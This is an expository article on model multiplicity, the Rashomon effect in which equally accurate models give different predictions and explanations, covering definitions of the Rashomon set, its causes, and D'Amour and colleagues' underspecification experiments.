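# Model multiplicity: equally accurate models that give different explanations

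## What does it mean for several models to be equally good?

Model multiplicity is the existence of many different models that predict about equally well on the same data. Statisticians and computer scientists also call it the Rashomon effect. It matters most when people fit a model to learn something from it, such as which genes are associated with a disease or which facts about a borrower predict default. If one model relies on a patient's age and an equally accurate model ignores it, accuracy alone gives no reason to believe either explanation.

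A model is a rule that takes in measured facts about a case, called features, variables or predictors, and returns a prediction. A loss function scores how wrong the predictions are. Common choices are mean squared error (the average squared difference between prediction and truth) for numerical outcomes and the error rate (the share of cases the model gets wrong) for yes-or-no outcomes. Analysts fit a model by adjusting it until its loss on the training data is low. They then measure its loss on held-out data, which come from the same source but were not used for fitting, because a flexible model can memorise its training cases and still predict new ones badly.

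Two kinds of score are commonly used to explain a fitted model. An importance score measures how much the model's accuracy over a whole dataset depends on a feature, and an attribution score measures how much a feature contributed to one particular prediction. Multiplicity is one reason why these scores, which describe the model, may not also describe the world.

### Breiman's Rashomon effect

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) borrowed the title of Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* (1950) for a situation he kept meeting in data analysis, where a class of equations contains "a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same minimum error. In the film, four people witness an incident that leaves one person dead. In court they report the same facts but tell very different stories.

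Breiman's simplest case is a choice of variables. An analyst has 30 candidates and wants the best linear equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five. The analyst usually keeps the one with the lowest error, but many others generally have errors within 1.0% of it. Breiman wrote out three such equations as examples. No variable appears in all three, and only one appears in two. He found the same thing with other kinds of model. When he trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random starting weights each time, he found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

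Breiman directed this point at fellow statisticians who fitted one equation, checked that it passed the standard tests of fit, and took its coefficients to describe nature's mechanism. Two of them could do this with the same data and reach different conclusions. Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman was not the first to notice the problem, since he quoted a 1989 textbook in which McCullagh and Nelder warned that data often support several models almost equally.

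### The Rashomon set

"About equally well" needs a definition before anyone can count such models or compare them. The usual one, in the form that Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, gives it, starts from a class of models F (all linear equations in certain variables, for example), a dataset D and a loss L. Let L* be the lowest loss that any model in F reaches on D. The Rashomon set for a tolerance ε is then

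R(ε) = { f in F : L(f, D) ≤ L* + ε }

or in words, every model in the class whose loss exceeds the lowest by no more than ε. The same set goes by several other names; Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, list "set of good models", "set of competing models" and "ε-level set" among them. Some researchers measure ε from a reference model, such as the one an organisation means to deploy, instead of from the best.

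A small example shows how different the members can be. Let x1 and x2 be two predictors, each standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.95. Let the outcome be

y = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + noise

where the noise has variance 1 and is independent of both predictors. No model can predict the noise, so the lowest possible mean squared error, computed as if on unlimited data, is 1.000, and the equation with both weights at 0.5 reaches it. Now take a model that ignores x2 and simply predicts ŷ = x1. Its error on any case is the noise plus 0.5·(x2 − x1). The difference x2 − x1 has variance 2 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.1; halving the difference divides its variance by four, which gives 0.025. The model's mean squared error is therefore 1.025. By symmetry the model ŷ = x2 also has 1.025. These two models have no variable in common, and each is only 2.5% worse than the truth. If the correlation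 is 0.5, the same calculation gives 1.25, and a tolerance of 0.03 that admitted both models before now shuts them out. (Refitting the single weight helps a little: the figures become 1.024 and 1.19.)

When the correlation between the two variables is 0.95, a linear model with weights 0.5 + a and 0.5 + b has an excess loss of a² + b² + 1.9·a·b, so the models within a given tolerance fill a long, thin ellipse. At a tolerance of 0.025, an analyst can move 0.5 of weight from one variable to the other, but can raise both weights together by only 0.08 each. Low loss therefore keeps the sum of the weights within a narrow range but barely restricts how that sum is divided between the variables.

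### Loss, model class and tolerance

Whether a model belongs to the set depends on how the analyst defines the set, and the easiest part of the definition to overlook is the class of models considered. If the analyst in the example considers only one-variable models, the lowest loss is 1.024. The x1 and x2 models both achieve it, so both belong to the set even at a tolerance of zero. If the class also includes two-variable models, the best of those has a lower loss than either.

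Which models count as equally good also depends on how performance is measured. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) compared sets of near-optimal models for medical, lending and criminal justice data, and the amount of disagreement inside a set changed with the measure that defined "near-optimal". The measures included AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, and calibration error, which is low when, for example, about 20% of the people given a 20% risk turn out positive. Ganesh and colleagues propose requiring models to be close on several measures at once, each with its own threshold. Their definition compares models two at a time, so it can count A and B as equally good, and B and C, but not A and C.

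The simplest way to set the tolerance is as a fixed margin. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, for instance, report results for all models whose error rate is within one percentage point of a baseline's. The main alternative is a percentage of the best loss, such as Breiman's 1.0%. *Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) uses this method, admitting any model whose risk (its expected loss) is at most (1 + ε) times the best. The two methods give very different results when the best model is very accurate. If it errs on 2% of cases, a margin of one percentage point admits models with error rates up to 3%, while a margin of 1% admits only those up to 2.02%. With either method, somebody has to decide how much extra error is acceptable, and that depends on how the model will be used.

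The third method treats models as equally good when the data can't detect a difference in their error. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) puts the boundary where the 95% confidence intervals of two models' error rates stop overlapping. It also applies McNemar's test, which uses only the cases that one model gets right and the other wrong, and tests whether the split is too uneven to be due to chance. Hsu and Calmon, in *Rashomon Capacity* (2022), suggest setting the boundary at the upper end of a confidence interval around the lowest observed loss. For a similar reason, Marx and colleagues advise choosing an ε large enough that the set probably contains the model that will do best in deployment, since that model may have done slightly worse in training.

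A statistical tolerance shrinks as data accumulate. In the two-predictor example, if everything follows a normal distribution, the gap of 0.025 between ŷ = x1 and the true equation has a standard error of about 0.03 with 100 held-out cases, which is too large to tell the two apart. With about 650 cases, the gap is twice its standard error. No number of cases will distinguish ŷ = x1 from ŷ = x2 by their loss, because their expected losses are identical. A gap of 2.5% may be too small to matter to someone choosing a model to use, whatever the sample size, but it is evidence for someone asking whether x2 matters, and a tolerance wide enough to ignore the gap discards that evidence.

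### The FICO credit data

Published work does not always state a tolerance. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) fitted seven kinds of model to predict default from 23 features of people's credit history, using a dataset that the American credit-scoring company FICO had released for a competition. Test AUC ranged from 0.757 for a random forest (a large collection of decision trees whose predictions are combined) to 0.806 for a two-layer additive risk model, which adds up points from several small scorecards. The paper describes "most" of the seven as comparable, then in the next sentence places all of them in the Rashomon set. Including the random forest requires a tolerance of nearly 0.05. That is generous, because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the forest's advantage over guessing is about a sixth smaller than the best model's.

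The paper's main point still holds under a stricter reading of "equally good", because its comparison of variables excludes the random forest. Rudin and colleagues computed model reliance for four of the models, which is the loss after scrambling one variable divided by the loss before. A value of 1.18 means scrambling the variable raises the loss by 18%, and 1.00 means the model does not depend on the variable.

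| Model | Test AUC | Outside risk estimate | Credit inquiries, last 6 months | Share of revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.789 | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine (RBF kernel) | 0.799 | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 0.806 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The four models' AUCs differ by at most 0.017, which is less than the spread across test folds that the paper reports for any one model (0.022 to 0.028), though a fold-by-fold comparison might still separate them. The sharpest contrast in explanations is between logistic regression and the additive model, which count as equally good even with a tolerance of only 0.005 in AUC. The share of revolving credit in use is the most important of the three variables in logistic regression but has no importance in the additive model.

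### Conflicting predictions and conflicting explanations

Equally accurate models can give different predictions for the same case, which is called predictive multiplicity. Marx and colleagues measure it against a baseline model with two quantities. Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one model in the set contradicts the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any one model in the set contradicts it. Ambiguity is always at least as large as discrepancy because it counts contradictions from all the models in the set, not just one.

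Their toy problem shows how discrepancy and ambiguity differ. It has 100 cases in four equal groups, arranged so that a linear classifier can get at most three groups right. Four classifiers do this, each getting a different group wrong. Swapping one for another changes 50 predictions, so discrepancy is 50%, but every case has some classifier that contradicts the baseline, so ambiguity is 100%. Two models can differ on a yes-or-no case only if one of them is wrong, so discrepancy can be at most twice the baseline's error rate plus ε, and the toy problem reaches that maximum.

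The news organisation ProPublica gathered real data about rearrest to examine a risk-scoring tool called COMPAS. The best linear classifier erred on 32.7% of the training cases in this data. Marx and colleagues searched exactly over all linear classifiers and found a discrepancy of 17% and an ambiguity of 44% among those whose error was within one percentage point of the best. When they instead fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with varying penalties, as an analyst without special tools might, they got 7% and 10%. Fitting a sample of models can therefore reveal multiplicity, but finding little in the sample doesn't show that there is little in the full set.

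Explanation multiplicity means that equally accurate models differ in which features matter, which can happen even when their predictions don't conflict. The models ŷ = x1 and ŷ = x2 produce predictions that correlate at 0.95 but use entirely different features. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found something similar in data from Catalan prisons. They collected 78 scoring rules at a tolerance of 0.01, with widely varying points for the same features. Two rules drawn at random gave the same prediction for a released inmate 91% of the time. Ambiguity is a stricter measure, since it counts every inmate for whom at least one rule differed. That was roughly 30% of inmates, as all 78 rules agreed on nearly 70%. Singh and Castillo had also required that no rule treat an adverse fact as lowering risk and that every rule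 have similar error rates across groups, and they suggest that these requirements may have reduced the disagreement.

Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, argue that models' disagreement over predictions is a poor guide to their disagreement over explanations, though it is easier to measure. A prediction is the value of the model's function at one point, while a feature's attribution depends on how that value would change if the feature changed. Two functions can have the same value at a point but different slopes there. In a linear model, a feature's attribution changes sign when its weight does, and Brunet and colleagues show that correlation between features widens the range of weights within a given tolerance. In the two-predictor example, the model ŷ = 1.2·x1 − 0.2·x2 has a loss of 1.049, so a tolerance of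 5% admits it, even though it counts x2 against the outcome that x2 in fact helps to produce.

Brunet and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice on three public datasets, covering credit card default, loan delinquency and car insurance claims. For each dataset, they trained 1,224 models (logistic regressions and two kinds of neural network) and kept the top 3%. They also retrained the best configuration 100 times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. They then explained the predictions for 1,000 held-out people with Shapley values, which attribute a prediction to individual features. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when the feature's actual value replaces a reference value, taken over all combinations of the other features. They used the same sampled comparisons for every model, so identical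 models would have received identical explanations.

When the threshold was set to accept half the applicants, two models from the same set disagreed on 4% to 13% of decisions. Their lists of the three most influential features, with the direction of each, differed for 36% to 84% of people, depending on the dataset and method. This test is strict because a swap between third and fourth place counts as a disagreement. The rate of outright contradiction, where a top-five feature raises the risk in one explanation and lowers it in the other, ranged from 0.6% to 63%. It was usually much lower among models that differed only in their seed.

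Brunet and colleagues also checked whether explanations agreed less for people whose predictions varied more between models. On the credit card and insurance data, the rank correlation was between −0.17 and 0.23, so models could predict nearly the same risk for a person but give different explanations for it. On the loan data, it ranged from −0.34 to −0.58, so variation in a person's predictions was some indication that the explanations would vary too.

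## Why do so many equally good models exist?

More data would resolve some conflicts between equally accurate models but not others, and Parikh sorts the causes of multiplicity on this basis. Statistical causes are small samples and noisy outcomes, and their effect shrinks as data accumulate. Structural causes are unmeasured variables and loss surfaces with several lowest points, and they persist however many cases of the same kind an analyst collects. Procedural causes are choices made by the analyst or the algorithm, such as the class of models, when training stops or the random starting weights.

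Statistical multiplicity vanishes with unlimited data, as Parikh writes, but only if the tolerance shrinks as the data grow. In the two-predictor example, the model ŷ = x1 has an expected loss 0.025 above the best, so with a fixed tolerance of 0.03 it stays in the Rashomon set even with unlimited data.

### Redundant features

Features that carry nearly the same information cause statistical multiplicity, while exact copies cause structural multiplicity. In the two-predictor example, it takes about 650 held-out cases to distinguish ŷ = x1 from the true equation. It would take about 3,200 if the correlation were 0.99 and 32,000 if it were 0.999. If the correlation were exactly 1, no number of cases would be enough, because any two weights that add up to 1 would give the same prediction in every case. Two genes that are always active together in the sampled patients are exact copies, although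 an experiment that switched one of them off could separate them.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, derive a general version for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty C on the squared weights. The Rashomon set is an ellipsoid around the best weights. Its half-length in a given direction is

√( ε / (σ² + C) )

where ε is the tolerance in total squared error and σ² measures how much the features vary in that direction, summed over all cases. With two standardised predictors and n cases, the direction that moves weight from one predictor to the other has σ² of about n(1 − correlation). For a correlation of 0.95 that is 50 with 1,000 cases and 500 with 10,000, so the ellipsoid keeps getting shorter. For exact copies it is zero at any sample size, and only the penalty keeps the ellipsoid finite. Ridge regression will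 then split the weight equally between the copies, but the equal split comes from the penalty and is not evidence about either variable.

### The argument from noise

Many datasets about people, in medicine, lending and criminal justice, seem to have large Rashomon sets, and redundancy doesn't explain why. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) attribute these large sets to noise in the outcomes and to the way analysts respond to that noise. Their argument concerns the Rashomon ratio, the share of all models in the class that belong to the Rashomon set.

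The explanation begins with the variance of the loss, which noise in the recorded outcomes can increase. Suppose a model errs on 10% of cases, and someone then flips 20% of the recorded yes-or-no outcomes at random. The model now errs on 26% of cases, and the variance of its loss per case rises from 0.09 to 0.19. The error rate measured on a sample of the same size is therefore a less reliable estimate of the true rate, with a standard error about 46% larger.

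This makes overfitting easier. Semenova and colleagues prove an upper limit on the generalisation gap (the difference between a model's loss on new data and on its training data), and the limit rises with the variance. A higher limit doesn't guarantee a larger gap, so the claim depends heavily on their experiments. When they added label noise to four real datasets and fitted decision trees of a fixed depth, the gap widened.

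An analyst who notices the gap usually switches to simpler models. To simulate this, the team chose the depth of each tree by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. The chosen depth fell as noise increased.

Finally, simpler classes have larger Rashomon ratios. A full decision tree with d levels of splits has 2^d end points, or leaves. Each leaf predicts yes or no, so a given set of splits allows 4 ways to label the leaves at depth 1, 16 at depth 2 and 256 at depth 3. Most of the added labellings are bad. Semenova and colleagues prove that the ratio falls with depth if every leaf of a good tree gets clearly more cases right than wrong and if some features are too weak to produce a good tree by themselves. Across 19 datasets, they found that the ratio fell as trees grew from one level to seven and as linear models grew from one variable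 to four.

One weakness of the argument as an account of conflicting explanations is that the share of good models can rise while their number falls. Deeper trees include more good models as well as more bad ones, so an analyst who switches to shallow trees may have fewer good models to choose from. The same is true of the paper's result for ridge regression, where noise in the predictors acts like a larger penalty C. By the ellipsoid formula, a larger penalty makes the Rashomon set smaller, and the share rises only because the class of allowed models shrinks faster. The share is more relevant to Rudin, who uses the argument to show that simple models can match complex ones on noisy data, provided that the simple class can approximate the complex one well.

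### Does noise enlarge the set itself?

To test whether label noise increases the number of good models, the class of models has to stay fixed. Semenova and colleagues did this with decision trees of depth 4 on 12 datasets. When they flipped up to 25% of the labels, the number of good trees rose on average. This happens because, if a share q of labels flips at random, the difference between any two models' expected error rates is multiplied by 1 − 2q. At 25% noise the differences halve, so a tolerance of one percentage point includes models that used to be two points worse than the best. Semenova, Rudin and Parr had already proved that random flips cannot shrink the set of good models in expectation, though the set stays the same if no model lies in the newly included range.

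With squared error, by contrast, noise in the outcome adds the same amount to every model's expected loss, so the differences between models don't change and a fixed margin admits the same models. A percentage tolerance admits more. In the two-predictor example, the expected loss of ŷ = x1 is 0.025 above the best. A tolerance of 2% of the best loss excludes this model when the noise variance is 1, because the margin is 0.02, but includes it when the variance is 2 and the margin is 0.04. A statistical tolerance also widens, because the number of cases needed to detect a given gap is roughly proportional to the noise variance.

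Noise can even shrink the set of good models. *Data as a Lever* (Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi, 2025) defines a good model by a fixed ceiling on its loss, and applies the same ceiling to slightly different versions of one dataset. If the classes overlap more in one version, some models' losses rise above the ceiling and those models no longer count as good. The proof covers versions that differ in a single case, and it assumes that the same one of the two differing cases has the higher loss under every good model. A fixed ceiling suits an analyst comparing ways to clean one dataset, because the standard for a good model should not change with the cleaning method. Comparisons between prediction tasks normally set the ceiling relative to each task's best model, which is why they tend to find more multiplicity where there is more noise.

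### What the Rashomon ratio measures

Semenova, Rudin and Parr estimated the ratio for 38 public datasets, using decision trees of depth seven and a tolerance of five percentage points. The ratios they call large are around 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ percent. (Parikh cites the paper for ratios above 10%, but its results for these datasets are nowhere near that.)

These tiny numbers come mostly from the sampling method. The team drew 250,000 trees at a time with random splits, but used the training data to choose the prediction at each leaf. They then multiplied the share of good trees by the probability that random labels would match those predictions on all 128 leaves, which is (1/2)¹²⁸, or about 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹. The ratio they report for credit card data is this number written as a percentage, so every sampled tree counted as good. For a mammography dataset, the reported ratio implies that about 47% did.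 The estimates are useful for comparing datasets, but their size mainly reflects the number of leaves.

On datasets with large ratios, five standard algorithms had accuracies within about five points of one another. The algorithms also performed similarly on some datasets with small ratios. Large ratios appeared in both noisy and clean data. Adding irrelevant features to a breast cancer dataset lowered the ratio, and adding copies of useful features raised it.

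When a model class is infinite, the ratio also depends on how the analyst spreads probability over it. Coupkova and Boutin (2024), in *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets*, call this choice largely arbitrary. Suppose the models are cut-off points on a single measurement, all equally likely within some interval. Widening the interval adds useless cut-offs and lowers the ratio, although the good models stay the same. Coupkova and Boutin instead represented linear classifiers as points spread evenly over a sphere and used them to separate two normally distributed classes. The ratio was close to 1 when the classes were far apart. As they moved closer together, it fell to a minimum of roughly 0.36 with one feature and 0.18 with two, when the class means were about two standard deviations apart. At that distance, the best classifier errs on about 16% of cases if the classes are equally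 common.

### More weights than data

Modern neural networks often have far more adjustable weights than training cases. A small linear system shows what follows. Suppose a model has three weights and two training cases. The first case has features (1, 0, 1) and outcome 3, and the other has features (0, 1, 1) and outcome 2. A perfect fit requires

w1 + w3 = 3 and w2 + w3 = 2

so the weights (3 − t, 2 − t, t) fit perfectly for any number t. With t = 0 the model ignores the third feature, with t = 2 it ignores the second, and with t = 3 it ignores the first and gives the second a negative weight.

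In both cases the third feature is the sum of the other two. If all data from this source follow the same rule, more cases never determine t, and all the models make identical predictions on held-out data. They disagree only about cases that break the rule. For (1, 1, 0), the three models predict 5, 1 and −1. Networks trained with different random seeds can differ in a similar way on unfamiliar data. If a training case breaks the rule, it adds a third equation, which fixes all three weights.

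*The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) proves that when a network has more weights (n) than training cases (d), the weight settings with zero loss usually form a surface of n − d dimensions, if any exist. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) extends this to networks with several outputs, where each training case gives one equation per output. A network with a million weights and ten outputs, trained on 50,000 cases, would have a zero-loss surface of 1,000,000 − (10 × 50,000) = 500,000 dimensions.

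Many networks with different weights compute the same function, so not all of these settings are different models in any useful sense. Zhao (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, attributes much of the redundancy in network weights to symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the function the same. The simplest is swapping two hidden units (the intermediate elements of a network) together with all their connections. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) explains that the number of possible orderings is at least the product of the factorials of the layer widths. Two hidden layers of ten units each already give about 13 trillion orderings that compute the same function. In networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its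 outgoing weights by the same number also leaves the function unchanged.

Swapping hidden units also helps explain why a network's loss surface has many separate low points. Take a network with two ReLU units that computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x. Swapping the units leaves the function unchanged, but averaging the original and swapped weights sets every weight to zero, so the network outputs 0 for every input. If the outcome equals x, the original and swapped weights both fit the data perfectly, while the weights halfway between them fit worse. Swaps don't change attributions calculated from a network's inputs and outputs, so they create no disagreement over which features matter. They affect only explanations that refer to particular hidden units. For this reason, the 2019 version of *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* recommends measuring the Rashomon ratio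 over functions or patterns of predictions, and warns that weights can be a poor substitute.

There are only finitely many swaps, so they can't produce a continuous surface of solutions on their own. Part of the surface comes from functions that agree on the training cases but differ elsewhere, as in the linear system, and part comes from spare units. In a network that is wider than necessary, two identical copies can replace one hidden unit and split its outgoing weight in any proportion, much as a linear model can divide weight between two copies of a feature. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) studies networks whose zero-loss solution is unique, apart from swaps, at the smallest sufficient width. When these networks are made wider, their zero-loss solutions form connected flat regions. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how many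 different functions fit the data.

### Choices that create ties

An analyst can create multiplicity by excluding the best model. The x1 and x2 models tie for best once the analyst rules out equations with both variables, and more data will never break the tie. Parikh points out that the lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero, does something similar when it picks one variable more or less arbitrarily from a correlated group. How the data are prepared also affects multiplicity. When Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi varied how they filled in missing values in income-prediction data, the share of people who received conflicting predictions from good models ranged from 14% to 24%.

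Random choices during training can also lead to different models. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) separately varied the starting weights, the order of the data and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Varying the starting weights often produced fewer near-optimal networks than varying the other two, but more disagreement among their predictions, so a larger Rashomon set is not necessarily more varied.

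### When the set is small

Rudin and colleagues note that Rashomon sets are small when a complicated function determines the outcome without noise. A model that departs from that function makes errors that the function itself doesn't. A large sample, features that don't duplicate one another and a model class that contains the true model also help keep the set small, as long as it includes only models almost as accurate as the best one.

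Sources disagree about whether multiplicity is greater or smaller when the classes are far apart. Rudin and colleagues expect a large Rashomon effect in such data and give the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which almost any method does well. Parikh uses the same example to argue that wide separation reduces multiplicity. The two positions are compatible if one refers to the number of good models and the other to how much their predictions differ. Many boundaries fit into a wide gap between classes, so there are many good models, but they agree on nearly all cases. They may still rely on different pixels. However, when Semenova, Rudin and Parr sampled trees for telling 4s from 9s, the measured ratio was zero because none of the trees was good enough. Trees that split on randomly chosen pixels are rarely accurate, even when every standard algorithm is.

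### Partial identification

Multiplicity is hardest to eliminate when it comes from unmeasured variables. Economists call a quantity partially identified if unlimited data of a given kind would narrow it to a range but not to a single value. Parikh treats this range as a Rashomon set with a tolerance of zero, in which every value fits the observable data perfectly.

His main example is a result by the economist Charles Manski about treatment effects. Suppose that half of a very large group of patients chose to take a drug, that 60% of them recovered, and that 40% of the others did. Nobody observed how the people who took the drug would have fared without it, or how the others would have fared with it. If everyone had taken it, the recovery rate would have been between 30% and 80%, depending on how many of the people who didn't take it would have recovered with it. If nobody had taken it,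 the rate would have been between 20% and 70%. The drug's average effect therefore lies somewhere between −40 and +60 percentage points. Adding patients would make the 60% and 40% more precise, but the range would still be 100 points wide and include zero.

Researchers need different data or an assumption to narrow the range. If a coin toss had decided who took the drug, the two halves would have been alike on average, and the effect would be 20 points. Without an experiment, an analyst can assume a limit on how strongly unmeasured factors influence both treatment and recovery, and report how the range changes with that limit.

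The direction of causes can be ambiguous in the same way. If X affects Y and Y affects Z, then X and Z are correlated but become independent once Y is known. The same is true if Y affects both X and Z. Intervening on X would change Z in the first case but not the second, yet no amount of observational data on the three variables can distinguish the two cases without further assumptions. Statisticians face a related problem with latent variables, which can be rotated without changing a model's fit. Philosophers of science call the general problem the underdetermination of theory by data.

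## Do models with the same test accuracy behave the same on new kinds of data?

Held-out accuracy can't distinguish between models, such as the solutions of the three-weight linear system, that differ only on cases the training source never produces. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for the same problem in working systems for image recognition, medicine and language.

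A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models with about the same held-out accuracy. A Rashomon set can also include good models that the procedure would never return. If the models it might return behave differently on other data, the procedure may return one that fails in use, even though an equally accurate one would have worked.

### Underspecification and structural conflict

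The more familiar explanation for such failures is a conflict between the training data and the task. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things the photographs don't show, so the most accurate model for those photographs has to use the ink. But the ink is missing in clinics that use the network before a doctor marks the lesion.

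If the data and the task conflict like this, identically trained models should fail in the same way, because high accuracy on the training source requires the bad feature. If the procedure is underspecified, they can fail differently, because the good and bad features predict the labels about equally well in the training data. Preventing a model from using the ink lowers held-out accuracy, but preventing it from using a feature it never needed should not.

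### An epidemic with two explanations

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate underspecification with the SIR model of an epidemic, which divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R). The number of infected people changes at the rate

dI/dt = β·(S/N)·I − I/D

where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine this difference but neither of its parts. With β = 0.5 and D = 5 the rate is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per day, and with β = 0.4 and D = 10 it is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

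The two pairs imply very different epidemics. Infections stop rising when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/(βD), which is 40% for the first pair and 25% for the second. The share of the population infected at that moment is

1 − (1 + ln(βD)) / (βD)

or about 23% for the first pair and 40% for the second. More extreme pairs fit the early counts just as well. If people are infectious for one day, the same growth rate implies a peak of about 3%, and if they are infectious for 100 days, about 86%.

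In the simulations, the data came from the SIR model itself, so the fitted equation had the right form and only β and D were unknown. The forecast still depended on the fitting algorithm's starting value for D. Later counts would distinguish the two pairs of β and D, because growth slows at different rates as fewer people remain susceptible. Once 30% of the population is no longer susceptible, infections grow at 0.15 per day with the first pair and 0.18 with the second. Epidemiologists who need an earlier forecast estimate D from studies of how long patients stay infectious, and β from data on how often people meet.

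### Retraining and stress tests

Researchers can write down all the good solutions of the SIR model but not those of a large neural network, so D'Amour and colleagues retrained each system several times, changing only something arbitrary, usually the random seed. They confirmed that the resulting models had nearly the same held-out accuracy, then ran stress tests, which are evaluations on data chosen to reveal behaviour that held-out accuracy doesn't measure. Some tests compared accuracy between subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. Others used data from a different source, such as a new camera, or altered one detail of an input to see whether the output changed.

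The team required more than a wide spread of stress-test results. They also checked whether held-out accuracy predicted which models would do well on the stress tests, since a close link would mean the models were not really equal to begin with. And they checked that the differences were systematic and not just noise from a small test set.

### The image experiments

The systems date from 2020 and earlier. The team trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also took Big Transfer (BiT), a larger network already trained on 300 million images, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times. The stress tests used ImageNet photographs with strong artificial damage, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the mean accuracy of each group of networks, with the standard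 deviation between networks in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread among the ResNet-50 networks was more than twenty times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones (2.4 points against 0.11). Noise can't explain this, because ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images, and if each network's errors were independent of one another, chance would produce a standard deviation of at most about 0.2 points. The larger BiT networks were much more accurate on every test, but their spread was still about twenty times as large on images with changed contrast, where it was widest, as on ordinary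 images.

However, most of the drop in accuracy was common to all the networks. The ResNet-50 networks lost about 56 points on pixelated images, and changing the random seed changed that loss by two or three points in either direction. Underspecification explains the differences between the networks, but not the drop they shared.

Models can also differ more than their average accuracy suggests. On ObjectNet, the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks varied only about twice as much as usual, but two networks gave different answers for 51% of the images, compared with 25% for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because networks that make more errors have more ways to disagree.

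### Medical images, genes and hospital records

The team fine-tuned ten copies of a network to assess photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Their performance varied more on images from a camera type that was absent from the training data than on the standard test set. There were only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test set, but the difference was still statistically significant after accounting for sample size (p = 0.007). Two networks with nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the fifth. A similar experiment with photographs of skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Only one of the four skin types tested showed more variation between networks than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03).

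The genetic experiment used linear models called polygenic scores, which add up the effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, here the pressure inside the eye. Neighbouring variants are often so strongly correlated that analysts group them into clusters and keep one from each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores by choosing different variants from the clusters, using data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The scores performed about equally well for British participants, but their performance varied far more for participants the study classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135. A standard rule for choosing the variants did slightly better than random choice in the British group and no better in the other.

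A version of the two-predictor example shows how this can happen. Let only x2 affect the outcome, so that y = x2 + noise with variance 1, and let x1 have a correlation of 0.99 with x2. A model that uses x1 has a mean squared error of 1.02, and one that uses x2 has an error of 1.00, so accuracy barely favours x2. In a population where the correlation is 0.5 but y still depends only on x2, the errors are 2.00 and 1.00.

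The hospital system predicted acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors diagnose the condition from blood levels of creatinine. Hospitals usually measure creatinine in a routine morning panel, but they take extra samples from patients who need closer watching, so the time of a test helps predict risk for reasons that have more to do with hospital routine than with the kidney. The team trained 15 models, using five seeds for each of three network designs, and all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the main accuracy measure. When the team shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that the diagnosis doesn't need, the models performed worse and their scores varied more.

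Two of the models differed only in their seed, but one was far more sensitive to these changes than the other, and the decisions that flipped were mostly for different patients or times in each model. An analyst's conclusion about how strongly hospital routine influences the predicted risk would therefore depend on which model they examined. The time of a test is not purely administrative, though, because kidney function varies over the day. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time stamp was just as accurate on held-out data, as one would expect if the procedure was underspecified and accurate predictions on this data did not require it.

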